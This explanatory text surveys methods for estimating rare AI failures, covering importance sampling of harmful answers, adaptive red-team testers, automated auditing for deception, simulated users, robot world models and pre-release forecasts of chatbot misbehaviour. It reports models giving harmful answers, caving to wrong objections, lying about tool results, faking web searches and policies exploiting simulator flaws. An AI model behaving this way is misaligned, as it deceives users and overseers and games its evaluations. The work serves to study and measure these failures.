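Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They made a less safe version of each model through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and used a judge model to identify the harmful ones. The weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful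 answers divided by the number of samples.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe one does so 20% of the time. If all harmful answers have the same weight, that weight is $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$. About 100 of 500 samples from the less safe model will be harmful, so the estimate will be $100\times0.0005/500$, or one in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

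Angell and colleagues report a smaller reduction, with their method matching the results of 10,000 plain samples using 10 to 20 times fewer. Real answers have unequal weights, which increases the variance. The comparison is also rough for the rarest failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers appears on average only once in 10,000 plain samples.

The weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so it can become as extreme as the weights of long conversations. One remedy in the study is to generate only the first tokens with the less safe model and the rest with the original model, so that each later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

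A worse problem arises when the less safe model rarely produces some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a second kind, which the less safe model gives only once in a million attempts. Its 500 samples will almost certainly include none of these answers, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the data will reveal the error. If one does appear, it will have a weight of 50 and add 0.1 to the estimate, which is a thousand times the true rate.

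Angell and colleagues also used plain sampling to show why testing one answer per request can mislead. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most probable answer, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These figures depend heavily on the judge that labels answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only harmless answers would appear to have a harmful one.

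Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one request. In the study, innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so estimating the rate in real use requires a sample of what users type.

### Multilevel splitting

Some failures need several unlikely events in a row. Suppose the refund agent opens a stranger's order in 1% of conversations. In 1% of those, the customer agrees to the refund without noticing the wrong item. In 1% of those, the payment check fails and the money goes to the stranger. The probability of the whole chain is

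$$0.01\times0.01\times0.01=10^{-6}$$

Multilevel splitting estimates each factor separately:

1. Start 10,000 conversations, each with a weight of 1/10,000. About 100 reach a stranger's order.
2. Save those 100 moments, including the state of the order software, and continue each one 100 times with fresh random choices. Each copy gets a hundredth of the original's weight. In about 100 of these 10,000 continuations, the customer agrees to the refund.
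3. Save and copy again in the same way. About 100 of the new continuations end with money going to a stranger.
4. Add up the weights of the failures. Each is now $10^{-8}$, so 100 of them give one in a million.

This takes 30,000 conversations, most of them partial. At best, the standard error is about 17% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 34 million conversations to match that precision. The error will be larger if some saved moments are more likely than others to lead to the next stage, because 100 copies of one unusual moment aren't 100 independent observations.

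*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the computation it requires grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of failure, while plain sampling requires computation that grows with $1/p$. If each stage has a probability of 10%, a failure that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes three more stages.

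Driving has no natural stages like these, so researchers define them by thresholds on a measure of danger. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) measures how close a simulated drive comes to breaking a traffic rule. At each stage, it discards the drives that have not passed the threshold, copies the others up to the moment they first passed it, and simulates each copy onward from there. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) sets the thresholds during the test by discarding a fixed fraction of runs at each stage. The method can find several unrelated kinds of failure because nobody has to specify in advance what a failure looks like.

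*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related technique to text. The method generates many answers in parallel with the original model. At set points it sorts the unfinished answers into groups, using the model's internal activations as a sign of where each answer is heading. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations by copying answers in groups that have few and dropping some from groups that have many. If a group has total weight $W$ and receives $n$ continuations, each continuation gets weight $W/n$, so the group's total weight does not change.

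Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. But bad grouping makes it less precise. If failures give no early sign, the program copies the wrong answers, so most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. Unlike importance sampling, the method needs no second model, and evaluators can reuse the same answers if they later change the definition of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive rare-event sampling to the activations instead of text.

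Splitting is difficult to apply to agents in practice because it requires copying the whole environment mid-run. The shop can copy a test version of its order software and a simulated customer, but not a live customer.

### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training included few positions that only a very different kind of player would create. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

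The adversary beat KataGo, a strong Go program, without playing Go well. Its most effective strategy led KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo then failed to detect that the opponent could capture the ring. Human experts learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs.

The 97% is one opponent's win rate against KataGo and doesn't measure how often KataGo would lose to players who don't know the strategy. It does show that a program with superhuman average results can reach positions that it plays badly.

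In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different neural-network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy. An evaluator who tested a defended program only against the known attacks would therefore have overestimated its safety.

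### Collision courses built from ordinary drives

Recorded drives contain very few near crashes, so *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns ordinary recordings into dangerous scenarios. The software builds an editable three-dimensional model of a recorded street and picks a point on the path the car took. It then computes a feasible route that brings another vehicle to that point at the same moment as the car, along with a way for the car to escape by steering or braking. It then renders new camera images and repairs their visual defects.

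From 53 recordings, the software made 1,060 attempts and found feasible routes for 979. The researchers selected 259 of these for rendering, and 188 passed the quality checks. They then retrained two driving planners on 100 of the scenes and tested them in NeuroNCAP, a separate interactive benchmark of collision courses:

| Planner | Collisions before | Collisions after | Path error on new dangerous scenes, before | After |
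|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 52.7% | 28.2% | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
| UniAD | 66.7% | 65.2% | 16.77 m | 1.99 m |

The path error is the distance from the computed escape route after three seconds in a replay test with 20 scenes. UniAD's error fell by 88%, but its collision rate hardly changed. SparseDrive's error rose while its collision rate fell by nearly half.

SparseDrive's improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Theocharous and colleagues used the version saved after the second of five rounds of training because its interactive results were best. If they measured those results on NeuroNCAP itself, the final score benefits from that choice. The 2,000 runs per planner also cover only 20 scenario combinations, each repeated 100 times.

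All these collision rates come from situations designed to end in a crash unless the car reacts. They can show that one planner avoids such crashes better than another, but converting them into crashes per mile requires knowing how often such situations arise on real roads.

### Fixed test cases and adaptive testers for language models

In a conversation, the tester's messages can serve as the disturbances. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed test cases from published benchmarks with a small language model that learned from the target model's replies. The small model received a reward after each attempt in which an automatic check found that the target had failed. Its training used a few thousand queries per target.

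One task tested whether a model would withdraw a correct answer when the user wrongly objected. Another tested whether it would ignore a preference that the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. These are the percentages of test conversations in which each target failed, using the version of the tester that writes two messages:

| Target | Withdraws a correct answer: fixed cases | Adaptive tester | Ignores a preference: fixed cases | Adaptive tester |
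|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 16.2 |

On the first task, the adaptive tester found a problem in four of the five models that the fixed cases almost entirely missed. On the second, the fixed cases found more failures in three of the five models, and their average failure rate was 25%, compared with 19% for the tester. That comparison is imprecise because, with only 20 fixed cases, each one counts for five percentage points.

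Huang and colleagues report average success rates for adaptive testing of 45% and 19% on these tasks and 77% on a third, in which the tester tried to make models produce harmful text. For each model, the averages use the better result from a one-message and a two-message tester. The two-message tester alone averaged 39% on the first task. On the third, the one-message tester was usually far better. For Qwen3 14B, its success rate was 96.0%, compared with 30.1% for the two-message tester.

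A success rate of this kind depends on the tester as much as on the target. The testers tended to settle on a single pattern that worked, so a 50% rate may reflect one weakness found repeatedly. The rate doesn't measure how many weaknesses a model has or how often ordinary users would trigger one. Training separate testers on different examples produced more variety.

The difference between fixed and adaptive tests can be larger when the system being tested uses tools. *CART* (2026) tested several commercial models. In agent tasks, replaying fixed prompts found almost no failures, while an adaptive tester found substantial failure rates in every model. The models' ranking also changed, so safety on single prompts did not reliably predict safety with tools. The paper describes its breakdown by type of risk as a "prioritised vulnerability map", not an estimate of how common the failures are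 in real use.

AI laboratories have also automated much of the work of a human auditor. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short written description of a situation. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 descriptions. Because people chose the descriptions and the auditor model adapted to each reply, the scores can help human auditors decide which transcripts to read but can't be used to estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

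### Checking a weakness on new cases

A search can also turn up apparent weaknesses that are due to chance. Suppose the agent's true resolution rate is 81% in each of 40 shops, and the evaluator tests 12 cases in each. There is a 92% chance that at least one shop will show seven successes or fewer, a rate of at most 58%, and so look like a weakness even though the agent does equally well in all of them.

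One recorded wrong refund is enough to prove that the agent can make one. To show that the agent does worse in a certain shop or on a certain type of task, evaluators need to measure its error rate on new cases from that group.

In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the tasks in two before the search begins. The evaluator uses one half to choose the best agent design and to look for types of task on which its advantage disappears, then fixes the design and the task types and tests them on the other half. If small changes to the first half would have led to a different weak spot, the evaluator makes no claim about the one found.

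One study tried such a search on 80 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running three agent designs twice on each task, for 480 runs in all. With the model Qwen3-8B, adding a planning step and a verification step raised success by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, a difference of three runs out of 80, but the gain disappeared on the other 40. None of the weak spots the search found was stable enough to report.

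The procedure could also have missed a real advantage because it had only 40 tasks for confirmation. In a simulation with 200 groups of runs, it found and confirmed a planted weakness 64.6% of the time.

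## How well simulated users and worlds stand in for real ones

In an interactive test, the agent's actions affect which situations it faces next, so something has to respond to those actions. In most benchmarks, a language model plays the customer and software imitates the shop or the physical world. The evaluator thus replaces the real environment $P$ with a simulated one, $\hat P$. The test estimates $\hat V(\pi)$, the policy's expected score in the simulator, but the shop wants to know $V(\pi)$, its expected score with real customers. Running more simulations makes the estimate of $\hat V(\pi)$ more precise but doesn't reduce the gap between $\hat V(\pi)$ and $V(\pi)$.

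### A simulated customer in τ-bench

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task runs as follows:

1. A language model receives a written instruction to play a customer with a certain goal, personal details and constraints. The agent does not see this instruction.
2. The agent receives the company's rules and a set of software tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings.
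3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result, and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for. The agent passes only if both are right.

The check ignores the steps an agent takes, so a refund agent that opened the garden hose's record by mistake and then corrected itself would still pass. An agent would fail if it found an acceptable solution that the benchmark's designers had not thought of.

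### 31 simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the rest of τ-bench the same. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks, so each task had three human conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers, including four that their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

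The models wrote longer and politer messages than people did. These are shares of the customer's messages, with GPT-4o as the example:

| The message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| has three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| proposes a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the order number if possible, a human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

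Human participants and simulated users also reacted differently when something went wrong. When an agent brought up the wrong flight booking, a participant answered "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to another request. These examples were hand-picked, and the percentages come from matching words across all messages, not just those that follow an agent's mistake, so they don't measure how people respond to a particular error.

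The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Picking the highest result from many simulators can exaggerate the gap, but 14 points is much more than the error of about 3 points expected from chance with roughly 500 conversations on each side.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying cooperative when it makes mistakes. The experiment does not isolate those habits as the cause, and one result does not fit the explanation well. UserLM-8B, one of four specially trained models, supplied nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The same was true of the other three. Zhou and colleagues attribute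 this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role. A simulator can therefore be too helpful in one way and too confused in another, and might match the human success rate by accident.

For this reason they also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on an index that combines its conversational habits, its ratings of the agent, and how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people. The best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at imitating people.

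Prompting the simulator to act more like a person did not work either, at least in a small trial with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new prompt told it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

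### Who decides whether the customer was satisfied

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were on average 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. GPT-5.1 also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful.

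The benchmark's own pass/fail results also agreed poorly with the participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because the scoring program rejects some acceptable solutions and a customer who is told a refund is on its way may not notice that it is for the wrong item.

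### Changing the simulator, or the people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two companies that tested the same agent with different simulated customers could easily conclude that they had tested different agents. The newer customer model may also have seen τ-bench in training, which would make its behaviour even less representative.

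To compare a simulated customer with people, the researchers ran every task five times with the simulated customer, then chose three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

A difference of five points looks harmless, but larger errors in opposite directions lie behind it. Seshadri and colleagues measure them with

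$$\sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. Tasks on which the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer had a 30.8% success rate with people. Those at the 60% level had only 39.0%.

The first of these gaps is probably overestimated. An agent that would complete a task 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier on a second set of simulated runs. This can't explain the shortfall at the 60% level, although that level has only three tasks.

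The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the difference remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries could be due to chance. Calibration errors for these smaller groups need careful interpretation because, with about 40 people per group, there are roughly 27 conversations at each level, and even a perfect simulator would show an error of about 5 points.

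Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and decided who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few customers who misunderstand, leave things out or follow half of a request.

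Some of those human errors may come from the experiment, though. Participants in both studies were acting from a script rather than dealing with a real problem, and a customer whose own kettle had broken would be unlikely to forget which product it was. This could make the human success rates too low. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants had played their part badly, which pushes the success rate in their study upward.

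### Robots in reconstructed rooms

Robotics researchers can run one policy in a simulator and on the physical robot, starting from matched scenes. To compare the success rates of several policies, they usually report Pearson's correlation $r$, which is 1 when the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. They also report the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the simulator reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j\right]$$

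Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. If three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, the violations are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so the MMRV is about 0.07. Swapping the first and last would give a much higher MMRV.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a room from a few minutes of video. It represents the visible surfaces as many small coloured discs, which it can redraw from any angle, and uses a physics engine to work out how objects move. Across a range of real environments, the average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.9. But before the test, the researchers gave the policies brief extra training on simulated demonstrations from other scenes to get them used to the simulator's images.

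That extra training matters a great deal. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built a similar system without it. They compared five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones, and reported a mean correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. When they ran the same policies in PolaRiS, also without extra training, the mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower. A simulator's fidelity depends partly on the policy under test, since a small visual flaw that doesn't affect one policy may stop another from finding the cup.

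If simulated and real scores were unrelated, $r$ would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time with only three policies and 2% of the time with five. Good agreement on seven tasks is unlikely to be luck, but the correlation for any single task is weak evidence.

For vehicles, the comparison of NAVSIM with Bench2Drive is weaker evidence, because a replay score was compared with simulator results, not with driving on real roads.

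### Video models as test worlds

A learned world model is a video generator that works without a physics engine. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and predicts what the cameras will show. The policy uses the predicted images to choose the next movements, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video model to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. In a check against more than 1,600 real trials, the model's ranking of the versions was accurate, but its predicted success rates were too low.

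The researchers also tested the simulator on scenes unlike its training data. They used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to the starting picture, then recreated those scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but over only a handful of conditions. All the policies did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between them to rank. Episodes lasted eight seconds, and in some of the simulator's videos an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another.

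Many world models have the opposite bias. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the baseline models often overestimate success compared with physical robots, and that a model that accurately replays recorded movements is not necessarily a good evaluator. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier in both tested models than on real robots, though the comparison used only five real runs per task and policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, with slightly inflated simulated scores. All its starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution, so the correlations are not evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

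The amount of computation a video model uses can also affect how it ranks robot policies. Generating each prediction in fewer refinement steps saves time, but with two steps, some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, which did better on the real robot.

The least favorable results come from *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven world models on 20 two-armed tasks with five policies. The reference was a conventional simulator, so the figures don't directly measure how well the models match hardware. Two runs of the reference had a correlation of 0.942 with each other. The best world model had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference, and the other six were between −0.307 and 0.260. These are averages of correlations within single tasks, which are harder to get right than a ranking pooled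 over many tasks.

The world models also showed policies failing at the wrong steps. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and at putting a block down in 16%. In one world model those rates were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have worked on the wrong movement.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions and measured the reference success rates again with new random seeds, so that lucky runs during the search would not exaggerate the differences. The world models underestimated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons. Turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced one policy's reference success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and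 two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. World models of this quality would be poor tools for the failure searches described earlier, which depend on finding small changes that cause large drops in reliability.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

So far the policies had no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's mistakes. That changes when developers use simulated scores to choose or train a policy. Write the simulated score as

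$$\hat V(\pi)=V(\pi)+e(\pi)$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Whoever picks the policy with the highest $\hat V$ favours a high $V$ and a high $e$ alike. Suppose 100 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 60%, and the simulator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner will appear to succeed about 72.5% of the time, and the whole improvement is error.

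Training makes this worse because it keeps altering one policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score, rather than just selecting among existing policies. The baseline world models in *DreamTrue* (2026) tended to show failed grasps as completed ones, and the line fitted to their predictions gives a success rate of about 9% to a policy that never succeeds. A robot trained in such a world could earn rewards for closing its gripper beside the cup instead of around it. Further training of the world model cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. But that test again used a simulator as the reference, and its 240 action sequences came from four existing policies, none of which had been optimized to exploit the world model's remaining errors.

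The refund agent could learn something similar from a customer who never objects. Reading the order number back takes an extra turn and gains nothing with this customer, so training would tend to remove that step.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes both parts of the problem. Agents overfit to the quirks of simulated users, and simulators become less realistic as agents explore states missing from the simulators' training data. The second is the coverage problem again, this time in the simulator's data. One check is the consistency ratio, which is the share of successful simulator runs that also succeed in the real environment. It stays high in structured environments and falls in open-ended ones. Developers can also limit what the simulator generates, for example by keeping the state of a simulated shop in a real database.

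Agents trained in a simulator don't always exploit it. The survey cites a case in which agents trained in a simulated office environment did better than agents trained in the real one, perhaps because the simulator gave more consistent feedback. But the test of whether training helped has to come from outside the training simulator, because if the same simulated customer trains and grades the agent, $e(\pi)$ inflates both results.

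### Ranking is easier than prediction

A simulator can predict success rates only if $e(\pi)$ is near zero for every policy, but it can rank policies correctly as long as the errors are similar enough not to reverse the policies' order. For example, a simulator that underestimates every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points still ranks them perfectly. The video model that Choromanski and colleagues tested came close to this, underestimating success rates but still ranking the eight versions of the policy accurately.

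The ranking may be enough for a shop choosing between two agents, but not for deciding whether either agent is fit to handle refunds, or how many staff to keep for the cases it gets wrong. A simulator that ranked one set of policies correctly may also misrank the next. An agent trained against the simulator will usually have a larger $e(\pi)$ than one trained elsewhere, so the simulator can rank those two in the wrong order even if its earlier rankings were reliable.

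The two studies with people show that success rates measured with simulated customers are inaccurate, by amounts that depend on the simulator, the task and the customer. Each study used only one agent with its human participants, so neither tests the weaker requirement that simulated customers rank agents in the right order.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For agents of similar quality, that set would still need to be fairly large. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 64% and 70% requires about 960 independent human conversations per agent, nearly twice as many as Zhou and colleagues collected for a single agent.

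## Forecasts before release checked against real use

Simulated customers behave differently from real ones, and recorded conversations don't react to a new agent at all. A developer can find out how much this matters by forecasting how often a model will misbehave, releasing it, and then measuring how often it does. OpenAI did this with several chatbots in its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

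1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, $X$, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known kind, have a grading model label the replies. The share that it flags is the forecast.
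5. After release, run the same graders on $X$'s replies to real users.

Let $d_Y$ and $d_X$ be the distributions of prefixes when people talk to the old and the new model. Let $m_c(h)$ be the probability that $X$'s reply to prefix $h$ shows misbehaviour $c$, and $\hat m_c(h)$ the same probability in the test software. The forecast and the real rate are then

$$r_c(X\to Y)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_Y}\left[\hat m_c(h)\right],\qquad r_c(X)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_X}\left[m_c(h)\right]$$

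Off-policy evaluation would reweight the old model's replies. Deployment simulation generates new replies, so it needs no weights, but everything before the scored reply still comes from conversations with the old model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about the results of software tools. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after registering them. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

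### Comparison with two simpler forecasts

Developers often test a new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI had such hard prompts for nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes in real rates over three releases. These are the numbers of changes whose direction each method predicted correctly:

| Size of the change in the real rate | Changes | Deployment simulation | Hard prompts |
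|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The advantage holds only for large changes, and developers can't know in advance which changes will be large. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, because no model had failed any of those prompts. On the other ten large changes, the hard prompts were right about seven and the other method about nine. The directions of the small changes may be partly noise, since a rate of 5 per 100,000 is only about ten cases in 200,000 conversations.

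Simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of these behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so forecasts can correlate highly with real rates just by separating the common behaviours from the rare ones.

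A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, simulation did no better than this overall (p = 0.66). The published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both methods, and the largest error was 21-fold for simulation and about 5-fold for the old rates. These are four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
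|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, while a forecast that reuses the old rate always predicts no change. Simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but selecting those categories favours simulation, because the old rate is off by at least 1.5-fold in all of them. Simulation was closer in 3 of the other 9 categories.

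The overall result depends heavily on the scoring rule. If a forecast gives probability $p$ to a behaviour that occurs in a share $q$ of replies, its loss per reply is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This rule gives common behaviours more weight. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts therefore counted for more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been left out. The old rate for that category was later corrected to 267.7. The team had first registered it as 74, which made the old rates look worse and gave a p-value of 0.20.

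Simulation predicted rates better than the hard prompts did, coming closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers converted results on the hard prompts into rates using data from earlier releases. They corrected an error in this conversion after seeing the real rates, so they don't treat the test as confirmatory.

### Separating the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 could have been wrong because the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5.2, or because the test software differed from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, with GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from its own real conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then a product:

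$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test environment}}$$

In the first factor, only the prefixes change, while the model and software stay the same. In the second, only the software and tools differ from real use, while the model and the source of the prefixes stay the same. The two factors can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by accident, for example if old prefixes halve the measured rate and the software doubles it.

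The prefixes changed the rate by at most about 2.5-fold in any category, so the environment must account for at least an 8-fold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the programs that generated replies in the test and in the product. They have since removed that difference. Tools such as web search will remain hard to reproduce because their results change over time.

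Before a release, a developer can check the simulated environment by running the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the rates in real use. This check won't reveal errors that affect only the candidate model, such as those that occur when it uses a tool in a new way.

The 2.5-fold limit directly measures the shift from replacing one model's histories with another's, and it is fairly small. It also includes changes in what people asked, because the GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from March. Within a single release, the median week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates was larger than the median change between consecutive releases. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation, but the variation still suggests that developers should take their prefixes from the most recent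 weeks.

### What the forecasts leave out

The candidate writes only one reply per prefix, so the simulation never includes the user's reaction to that reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. This result may not hold for an agent that takes a hundred steps without human correction. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, and the prefixes might matter more if the candidate differed greatly from the model it replaced.

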